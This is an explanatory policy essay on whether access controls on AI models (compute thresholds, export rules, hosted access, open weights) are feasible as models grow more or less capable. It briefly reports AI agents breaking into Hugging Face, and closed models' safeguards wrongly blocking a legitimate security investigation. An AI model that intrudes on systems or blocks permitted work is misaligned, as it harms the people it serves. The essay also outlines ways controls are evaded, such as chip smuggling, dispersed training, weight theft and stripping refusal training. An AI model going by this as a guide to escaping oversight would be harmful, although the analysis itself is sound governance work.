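# Does the Feasibility of Controlling Access to AI Depend on How Capable the Model Is?

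## What does it mean to control access to an AI model?

Controlling access to an AI model means deciding who may build it, hold a copy of it or use it, and having some way to enforce that decision. Governments try to do this with export rules and reporting duties. Companies keep their best systems on their own servers and close the accounts of people who misuse them. Interest in such measures has grown as AI systems have become better at tasks with obvious criminal or military uses, especially breaking into computer networks and giving expert advice on biology. But the same systems write ordinary software and answer ordinary medical questions, so restricting them affects many people who mean no harm.

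Much of the policy debate is about which AI models it is feasible to control access to. Many people think it is feasible only for the most powerful ones. Their reasons depend on what a model physically is and how it gets from a laboratory to a user.

### Training and running a model

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine what it produces from a given input and hold what it has learned. In pre-training, the first stage and the one that uses the most computing power, a developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading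 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and rewards for good answers, and trains it to refuse some requests.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers. The data centre used for training may have been very expensive, but the file can be copied like any other, and a person who has a copy doesn't need the original data or chips to use it.

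Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 US executive order that required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The next administration revoked the order. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 30,000 such chips running at full speed would take about five and a half weeks.

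Inference means running a finished model, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. One answer uses a tiny share of the compute that training took, but popular models produce billions of answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more inference compute than older models did.

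### Hosted models and downloaded models

Most people use AI through hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's computers and users send requests to them. Users may type into a chat window or connect other software through a programming interface (an API), and some developers let customers adapt a model without handing over the weights. In each case the provider can monitor, limit or refuse requests, or cut the user off. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and that it had banned the accounts. CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic could find them partly because everything ran through a system it oversees.

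An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. "Open source" is a stricter term, which normally implies that the training code and data are published as well. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation, or withdraw the model.

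There was an example of each kind in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not easily screen its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. At about the same time, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. No company or government can now take that model back, a point that *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, makes about open models generally. By contrast, Anthropic could restore access to Fable once the government lifted its controls on the model, which it had done by 2 July, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*.

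### Six points of control

Between the chip factory and the person who types a question, there are six places where someone can try to restrict access.

Control over access to AI can start with chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is much easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models, because it is a physical good. A large cluster of chips draws a lot of power and is hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, and a few firms dominate several steps of production. In October 2022, the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI.

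The next point of control is the training run. A government can require notice of the run, a licence for it, or tests of the resulting model before release. This works if the run is large enough for officials to know about it.

A developer that wants to keep a model closed must also protect the stored weights from theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A theft would have much the same effect as publication, but without any precautions the developer might take before publishing. A rival can also gain part of a model's ability without obtaining the weights, by training its own model on the first one's answers (distillation).

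Hosted access is the fourth point of control, and the most flexible. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends using it to limit who can run queries, which queries they can run, and at what scale. Chatham House assumes that people will get around any single control, so it recommends three layers of compute thresholds for training, restrictions on inference, and identity checks on people who use frontier systems through the cloud, which are much harder to evade together than individually.

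After a developer publishes a model's weights, hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people go to find models, can still delist it. Delisting stops many casual users, but not a determined person, who can look for a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere.

The user's own machine is the last point of control and the weakest. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can often undo that training with little effort. Some models, however, are too large to run on the user's own machine. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Many people who "download" such a model will therefore run it on rented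 servers, and the owner of the servers could check who they are. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that possession of the weights will matter somewhat less if good performance comes to depend on heavy computing at the time of use.

For an open-weight model, the effective controls are those on chips and training runs. These controls apply before release and depend on the model being large, which is the main technical reason to think that control is related to a model's capability.

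### The frontier and the middle

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. In October 2026 CBS News used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as examples of advanced closed models, and both companies have since released successors. A mid-tier model is clearly below the frontier but good enough for serious work, and it is usually cheap or downloadable. GLM-5.2 is one example, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is another. In AISI's tests of models attacking a simulated corporate network, a full-length run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

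The boundary between frontier and mid-tier models is blurred. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall, but also reports that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Both terms describe a model's rank rather than how much it can do, so a mid-tier model today may match a frontier model from last year.

### Four positions

The case for controlling only frontier models rests on how few parties are involved. A frontier training run needs a data centre that its owner cannot hide, chips from a handful of suppliers, and a budget that few companies have. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of the better-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A regulator can identify such firms and deal with them directly. With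 less capable models, the regulator faces an unknown number of users, each with a file that costs nothing to copy, and enforcing a rule on them would mean inspecting a great many private computers. Sastry and colleagues accordingly advise governments to leave small-scale computing out of compute controls altogether. They add that specialised military models could be very dangerous despite needing little compute, and say that these call for other tools.

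The opposing view starts from how people use the models in the middle. Its best-known recent statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed. It recommends frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and efficient, specialised models everywhere else, since no hospital or factory will pay top prices for billions of routine tasks. Open weights also let an organisation keep its data private and avoid dependence on one supplier, and they give defenders tools comparable to attackers'. Several signatories sell chips or cloud computing and profit when open models spread, but the argument does not depend on their motives. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes a case from 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The safeguards on leading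 closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so its staff turned to a version of GLM-5.2, which helped them work out how the intrusion had happened.

Some evidence of how widespread such use has become comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, Dawn reported. OpenRouter's users already compare models from different companies, so the shift in the whole market was probably smaller.

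In practice, the two camps want similar things for most models. The July letter concedes half of the first camp's argument, that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter, but days later he wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and favoured exempting less capable models from mandatory testing. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain based on this overlap. The leading laboratories would get legal permission to cooperate on security at the frontier, and in return would regularly release capable open-weight models below it.

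The two views rest on different reasons, so they lead to different conclusions if circumstances change. Suppose engineers found an easy way to trace and disable every copy of a downloaded model. Someone who wanted to concentrate control on the most capable models because it fails for less capable ones would now have grounds to extend it. Someone who wants mid-tier models to stay unrestricted because they are useful would object as much as before. Suppose instead that a mid-tier model turned out to give real help to a bioterrorist. The argument from usefulness would then weaken. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which argues for permitting powerful open models by default, would still allow restrictions where a risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure can reduce it. The argument from feasibility would not change, because attempts to control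 the model would still fail despite the danger.

Because of that second possibility, some people say that control must reach lower. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) says existing policy assumes a "Big Compute" picture, in which the dangerous models are closed, famous and trained on large clusters that officials can track. It argues that technical change is moving away from this picture, towards models that are small, hidden, augmented, decentralised or open. Since nobody can contain the weights after release, people who take this view want decisions about access made earlier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release instead of a single choice between open and closed. Amodei's proposal is partly similar, because he would require every sufficiently capable model, including open ones, to undergo safety tests before release.

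Others doubt that access to even the most capable models can be controlled for long. The policy analyst Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that restrictions on chips can limit how many organisations train frontier models. But she argues that a regulator worried about terrorists cares about one particular ability, and the cost of reproducing it drops quickly after the first model has it. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, think that restrictions delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, and that governments wanting a longer delay would have to license releases and perhaps limit what researchers may publish. They and Toner would put most of the effort into making society less vulnerable. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation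 to Advanced AI*, had already argued for such adaptation as a complement to controls that become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

### Can it be done, for how long, and is it worth it?

These positions often look more opposed than they are, because they answer different questions.

Whether access can be controlled depends on where the control is applied and whom it has to stop. Delisting a model from Hugging Face may be enough to stop a bored teenager but useless against an intelligence service. People in this debate often use "tractability" to mean the prospect of restricting access effectively, with a burden that both the enforcers and the people subject to the rules will accept.

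How long control lasts is a separate matter, and the value of a delay depends on what people can do in that time. A few months may let software companies repair their most exposed products, but would help little against a new pathogen if Amodei is right that defence in biology takes years even in the best case.

Restricting access can also do harm. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) warns that too little caution raises the risk of misuse, while rules that are too tight can centralise power or stifle critical research, and that either mistake could be hard to reverse. A government might be able to restrict a model for a useful length of time and still have good reason not to. Equally, a control that is sure to fail within a year might be worth having if that year is a dangerous one. Toner supports some targeted delays on those grounds, but rejects the idea that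 they could hold indefinitely.

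## Why is access easiest to control for the most capable models?

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, which people can copy. Sastry and colleagues point out that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But someone has to make, ship, house and power each chip, so a developer who needs a great many chips needs the cooperation of other companies.

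The most capable models need a great many chips. One of the best public estimates for a very large training run is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power. That equals 100,000 chips working for more than three months. Epoch AI also estimates that the run cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, though it had to rely largely on vague public statements by xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training grows 3.5-fold. If costs followed that trend, a comparable run in mid-2026 would have cost roughly $1.7 billion.

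### What makes chips governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware can be governed because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few companies supply it. These reasons apply much more strongly to a cluster of 100,000 chips than to a handful.

A large cluster can be detected because it needs so much space and power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the buildings can cover several football fields. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Outsiders can identify such sites in other countries too. For example, Epoch AI lists Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China and estimates its computing power at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. By contrast, a server with eight chips draws about ten kilowatts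 and would fit in almost any office.

Even when outsiders can find a data centre, they have difficulty telling whether its chips are training a language model, answering customers' questions or choosing advertisements, so a regulator needs the owner to report how the chips are used. Outside tracking is also incomplete. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the group's map of large sites covers less than half of the world's AI computing power.

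Chips are excludable because each has a limited capacity and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government could therefore cut either developer off by giving orders to a few suppliers. The world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips in August 2026, according to *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues. A training run like Grok 4's would occupy one in every 200 of them, and few suppliers could provide that many, but someone who needs only eight chips can try small suppliers until one agrees.

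Training compute can be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and by how long they ran. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 246 million hours on H100s would give roughly 9 × 10^26 operations at full speed. No cluster runs at full speed throughout, so this is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Frontier laboratories have stopped reporting how many parameters their models have, but Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, says that outsiders can still estimate training compute.

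Laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute depend on estimates of that compute, which are never exact. Errors matter less when the training runs that worry the regulator are larger. An inspector who loses track of 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster has lost 1,000 chips. That hardly matters if a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train, but if it takes 1,000, the inspector may have missed the entire run.

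The supply chain for advanced AI chips is concentrated at several stages. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of these chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips (GPUs) in 2023, but it now has stronger competition. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Ownership of AI chips, however, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

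A concentrated supply chain is most useful for controlling chips that have not yet left the factory. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether governments could still halt large training runs, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Frontier developers constantly need new chips, while a small project can make do with old ones, which the manufacturer no longer controls.

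### Training a model and running it

Controlling chips is much less useful once a model exists. Barnett says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run. To answer a question, a computer only has to hold the weights in memory and run one conversation through them. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold such a model, and a 100,000-chip cluster could run more than 7,000 copies of it.

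A regulator who wants to prevent training therefore has one large target and several months to find it, whereas preventing use requires finding every copy, and any 13 of the world's 20 million AI chips might be running one. The harmful use may also take only an afternoon. Sastry and colleagues add that the harm need not be proportional to the amount of use. If someone gets a model to design a new pathogen once, the design can spread without further help from the model. They conclude that rules on use can't prevent the worst outcomes on their own, and that governments also need to regulate development.

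A government can find a large AI service about as easily as it can find a training run, because a company with millions of customers needs thousands of chips in specialised data centres. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing power went on serving users. A government would struggle to find a small group running a few copies of a model in private, which is the kind of use that people worry about most. Barnett and Ord both accept that private use would be easier to police if a model were dangerous only when running on a large cluster.

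### Few developers, with their own reasons for secrecy

Frontier developers are few enough for a regulator to know each of them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. OpenAI used the most, at around 1.7 million, and SpaceXAI the least, at around 600,000. Epoch AI also notes that users outside the top laboratories have much of the world's AI computing power. Unlike a rule about frontier developers, a rule about AI chips in general would affect all of those users too.

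Leading developers also have commercial reasons to do some of what a regulator would want. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that went on the final training runs of the models it released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Much of the rest went on finding out what works. A competitor who obtained the weights could avoid that expense, and one who learned enough from the model's answers could avoid part of it. The company therefore has good reason to keep its weights secret and monitor how customers use its models. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign.

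The same figures also give a reason for doubt, because if most of the cost of a frontier model lies in exploration, a follower may be able to get the same result with far fewer chips. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that copies what works should be able to devote a larger share of its research computing to final training runs. MiniMax's share was 23%, well above OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only 12%, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

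Secrecy also depends on a company's choice, whereas a data centre needs electricity whatever the company decides. Any of the five companies could publish its best weights, and a regulator that had relied on commercial self-interest to keep them secret would then have no other way to control access to them.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, which provides a fair amount of evidence about how well such controls work against determined buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing power, 3% of the world's, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

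Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the publicly alleged cases of diversion, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled them up for undetected cases. This gave about 530,000. Second, it estimated sales on the Chinese grey market from the number of dealers and the size of their orders, which gave about 700,000. The detection rate used in the first estimate is little more than an informed guess (Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%), and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

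Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Trade statistics also look suspicious, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that searched government records and trade data for diverted chips, thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips.

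Smuggling on this scale is a serious problem for controlling frontier training, but it doesn't make control impossible. Many of the chips travel in small lots, and one dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. To train a frontier model on them, somebody would have to gather them in a large data centre that foreign governments could probably find. OpenAI alone had more than two and a half times as much computing power as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China. But if the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, some lots are very large, since that case involved around 80,000 chips. The US government also can't switch off a cluster in China, even when it knows where the cluster is.

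The same amount of smuggling is enough to overwhelm control over use, because the equivalent of 660,000 H100s could hold about 50,000 copies of a terabyte-sized model.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home. It adds that Malaysia's government was checking the account. According to Tom's Hardware, the engineers' company had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but as Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian side asked the company to register in Malaysia. Such arrangements weren't necessarily illegal. As of April 2026, US export rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips in other countries, subject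 to sanctions lists and limits on how the chips were used. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling excludes these arrangements.

Renting should be easier to stop than smuggling, because the chips stay in a known building and their owner can still cut the customer off. Barnett would like governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and steer those buyers towards renting, since this keeps the hardware in a few large sites. But the data centre has to know who its customer really is, and a chain of subsidiaries can make that difficult.

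### Training across many small clusters

A developer that smuggles or rents chips usually still needs a large cluster. Distributed training could remove that need. Normally, the chips in a training run exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections, so developers keep them close together. In some forms of distributed training, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally merges its changes with the others, so slower, long-distance connections may be enough. Barnett calls this one of the main ways someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on clusters too small to attract monitoring, and notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on it.

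Developers already train models across more than one building. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several buildings, and Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the cluster's first stage, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. But Prometheus is designed to draw about a gigawatt, which makes it conspicuous. Barnett gives no example of anyone secretly training a frontier model on scattered clusters.

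Splitting a frontier training run across many sites would make it harder to detect, but this would be hard to do because the run would still need as many chips. A run like Grok 4's, spread over clusters of 1,000 chips, would take 100 sites that each drew more than a megawatt, and one leak could expose the whole project. Someone would also have to buy the 100,000 chips, mostly from the same few suppliers. Megaspeed's imports were worth about $34,000 per GPU, and at that price the chips would cost more than $3 billion.

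Smaller models are harder to control because a developer who needs only 1,000 chips could put 50 in each of 20 places, with each place drawing only about 60 kilowatts. Barnett suggests several countermeasures, such as capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. Each would bring more ordinary computing under inspection, and competent adversaries might still disguise their traffic.

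### Stolen weights

A thief who takes the weights of a frontier model gets around every control on training. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, and the thief can run the model on a dozen or so chips. Reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, according to Stanford HAI, while training compute has continued to rise. Frontier training runs have become more conspicuous over that time, but the weights may be about as easy to transfer as before.

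Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could steal even closed models such as GPT-4, and that criminals and hostile states would have less to fear from the law than ordinary users do. Barnett adds that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. If a thief shares the weights with only a few people, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but it would be extremely hard to confirm that they had. If the thief posts the weights online, anyone with a small cluster can run the model.

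## Why does control get harder as a capability gets cheaper?

Even if nobody steals or publishes a model's weights, other developers can eventually train an equally good model for much less money. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives both examples and builds a simple model of who can train what, and when.

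### Two effects of cheaper training

The model starts with a developer who invests i dollars in a training run. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms convert the operations into performance, p. Putting the two steps together gives

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and may appear suddenly as performance rises.

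Both functions improve over time, as chips deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms get more out of each operation. As a result, $10 million will buy more performance next year than it does this year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Since spending less buys less performance, some smaller sum will then be enough to match this year's $10 million model. This fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance is the access effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up and to the left, with the performance effect as the vertical shift and the access effect as the horizontal shift.

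Pilz and colleagues then follow three developers: a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" when its performance passes some threshold. At the start, none of them can afford to reach it. The large company can after one round of improvements, the smaller firm after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large company is well past the threshold and may have discovered new capabilities that the other two can't yet afford.

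The largest investors stay ahead because, in the simplest version of the model, every improvement multiplies everyone's budget by the same factor. A company that spends 100 times as much as a rival therefore keeps its 100-fold advantage, but the rival can still reach any given level of capability by waiting. If the cost of a given capability falls 4.2-fold a year, a developer with 1% of the leader's budget can match the leader's current model in about 3.2 years, by which time the leader will have made another 3.2 years of progress. The wait gets longer if the leader's budget grows while the rival's stays fixed. At the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier training costs, each year's frontier model would take the rival about ten months longer to match than the previous year's.

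This version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same chips and algorithms, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest firms, and those firms increasingly keep their algorithms secret and design their own chips. The third assumption understates how quickly a capability can spread, since a developer that publishes its weights spares everyone else the cost of training.

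Leaders can also lose their advantage when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a useful improvement, and smaller developers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Some dangerous abilities may have one too. If a model can already give a novice complete and correct instructions for making a pathogen, a better model adds little danger, so a cheap model that reaches the same point is about as dangerous as the best one. The leaders also may not be able to use their better models to protect everyone else. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

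### How quickly the cost falls

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach it by a factor of three each year, and the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years (a factor of about 1.41 a year), the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.41, or about 4.2, each year. Training would cost about $24 million after one year, $1.3 million after three and $73,000 after five.

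The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table shows the result for four rates, assuming the same hardware improvement each time.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to fall to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | $35 million | $4.4 million | $550,000 | 6.6 years |
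| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | $24 million | $1.3 million | $73,000 | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | 14-fold | $7.1 million | $35,000 | $180 | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 85-fold | $1.2 million | $160 | 2 cents | 1.6 years |

The 60-fold rate comes from about two years of data, which is too little to support a projection that a $100 million capability will cost two cents in five years. But the last column is less sensitive to the rate than the others. The highest rate in the table is 30 times the lowest, while the longest wait is only about four times the shortest. A regulator who can't tell whether the true rate is threefold or tenfold still knows that a capability costing $100 million today will probably cost $100,000 within about five years.

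These sums cover only the computing for the final training run, not staff, data or failed experiments, so a group that had to work out the method itself would pay considerably more.

Scharre (2024) made a similar projection in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He assumed that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, which together reduce costs about 3.7-fold a year. He estimated that GPT-4 cost roughly $50 million to train in 2022, so a model of equal ability would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. He describes the trend as a thousandfold fall in five years, though his rates give about 740-fold. Over the same period, he expected the cost of a frontier training run to rise from $50 million to $1.5 billion, close to the $1.7 billion that Epoch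 AI's cost trend implies for mid-2026. He concluded that a handful of rich companies would dominate the frontier, but that each capability they reached would spread widely within a few years.

Scharre also estimated how much difference chip controls make. In the model above, export controls limit f_h but don't affect f_a. He imagined a developer with no access to chips newer than those of 2020. In 2024 that developer would have had to pay about $1 billion for a frontier model that cost everyone else $280 million, and by 2027 it would have to pay roughly ten times as much as others. It would soon have to give up on building frontier models. But better algorithms alone would have reduced the cost of matching GPT-4's abilities to $7 million by 2024, compared with $4 million for developers who could also buy the latest chips. Scharre concludes that even perfectly enforced controls would leave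 such a developer only two or three years behind, provided that new algorithms remain widely available.

He was careful about that proviso, since hardware progress could stall and the leading laboratories had already begun to withhold details of their methods. But outsiders can improve algorithms by experimenting on small models, and some of the laboratories' knowledge leaks out.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

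For some years the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three similar figures: an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a calculation from open-model prices that gives about threefold a year, and Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year.

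Much higher figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once someone has reached it, which is the rate that matters most for control. The post covers models from 2023 to 2025 and rates their ability by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. A weighted average of the lines gives a fall in required compute of about 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold.

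The individual trend lines vary much more than either summary figure suggests. One implies a twofold fall each year and another a 30,000-fold fall, and some rest on only two or three models. Commenters objected that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. One critic blamed two famously inefficient models for the result, but withdrew the claim after a new calculation without them gave 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The same critic then predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model's score would fall about 13-fold over the following year, which is still well above threefold. The post's own forecast was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200.

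Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The estimates it reviews run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold once their error margins are included. Researchers often don't know how much compute was used to train a model, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for anyone to track progress on one benchmark for long. Statistical methods that use more of the data have other problems. One assumes that all laboratories have equally good techniques at any given date, which is plainly false and might make its estimate of growth up to nine times too fast. Comparing two models directly avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold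 improvement a year.

Control also depends on where the efficiency gains come from. Epoch AI points out that if training efficiency rose tenfold a year, training DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than training GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. Better training data, including data generated by stronger models, probably accounts for much of the gain. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A follower who saves money this way needs access to a stronger model, and that access is easier to refuse if the model is hosted.

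Small developers may also be unable to get some of the efficiency gains. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, reports that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Innovations that help equally at every size improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. If that is right, the access effect is weaker for an individual with a few chips than for a company with a few thousand, and the headline rates overstate how quickly the individual will catch up. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the scale that the paper's main conclusions are about, and they did not test improvements in data or post-training.

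### The best model and a fixed ability

Whether falling costs defeat a policy depends on what the policy is meant to control. Toner distinguishes frontier targets, which are the most capable models at the time, from fixed-capability targets, which are any models with a specific ability. An official who wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target and can concentrate on the largest training runs. If the official wants to stop novices from getting help to make smallpox, the target is a fixed capability, and the number of developers to watch keeps growing. Toner observes that an ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

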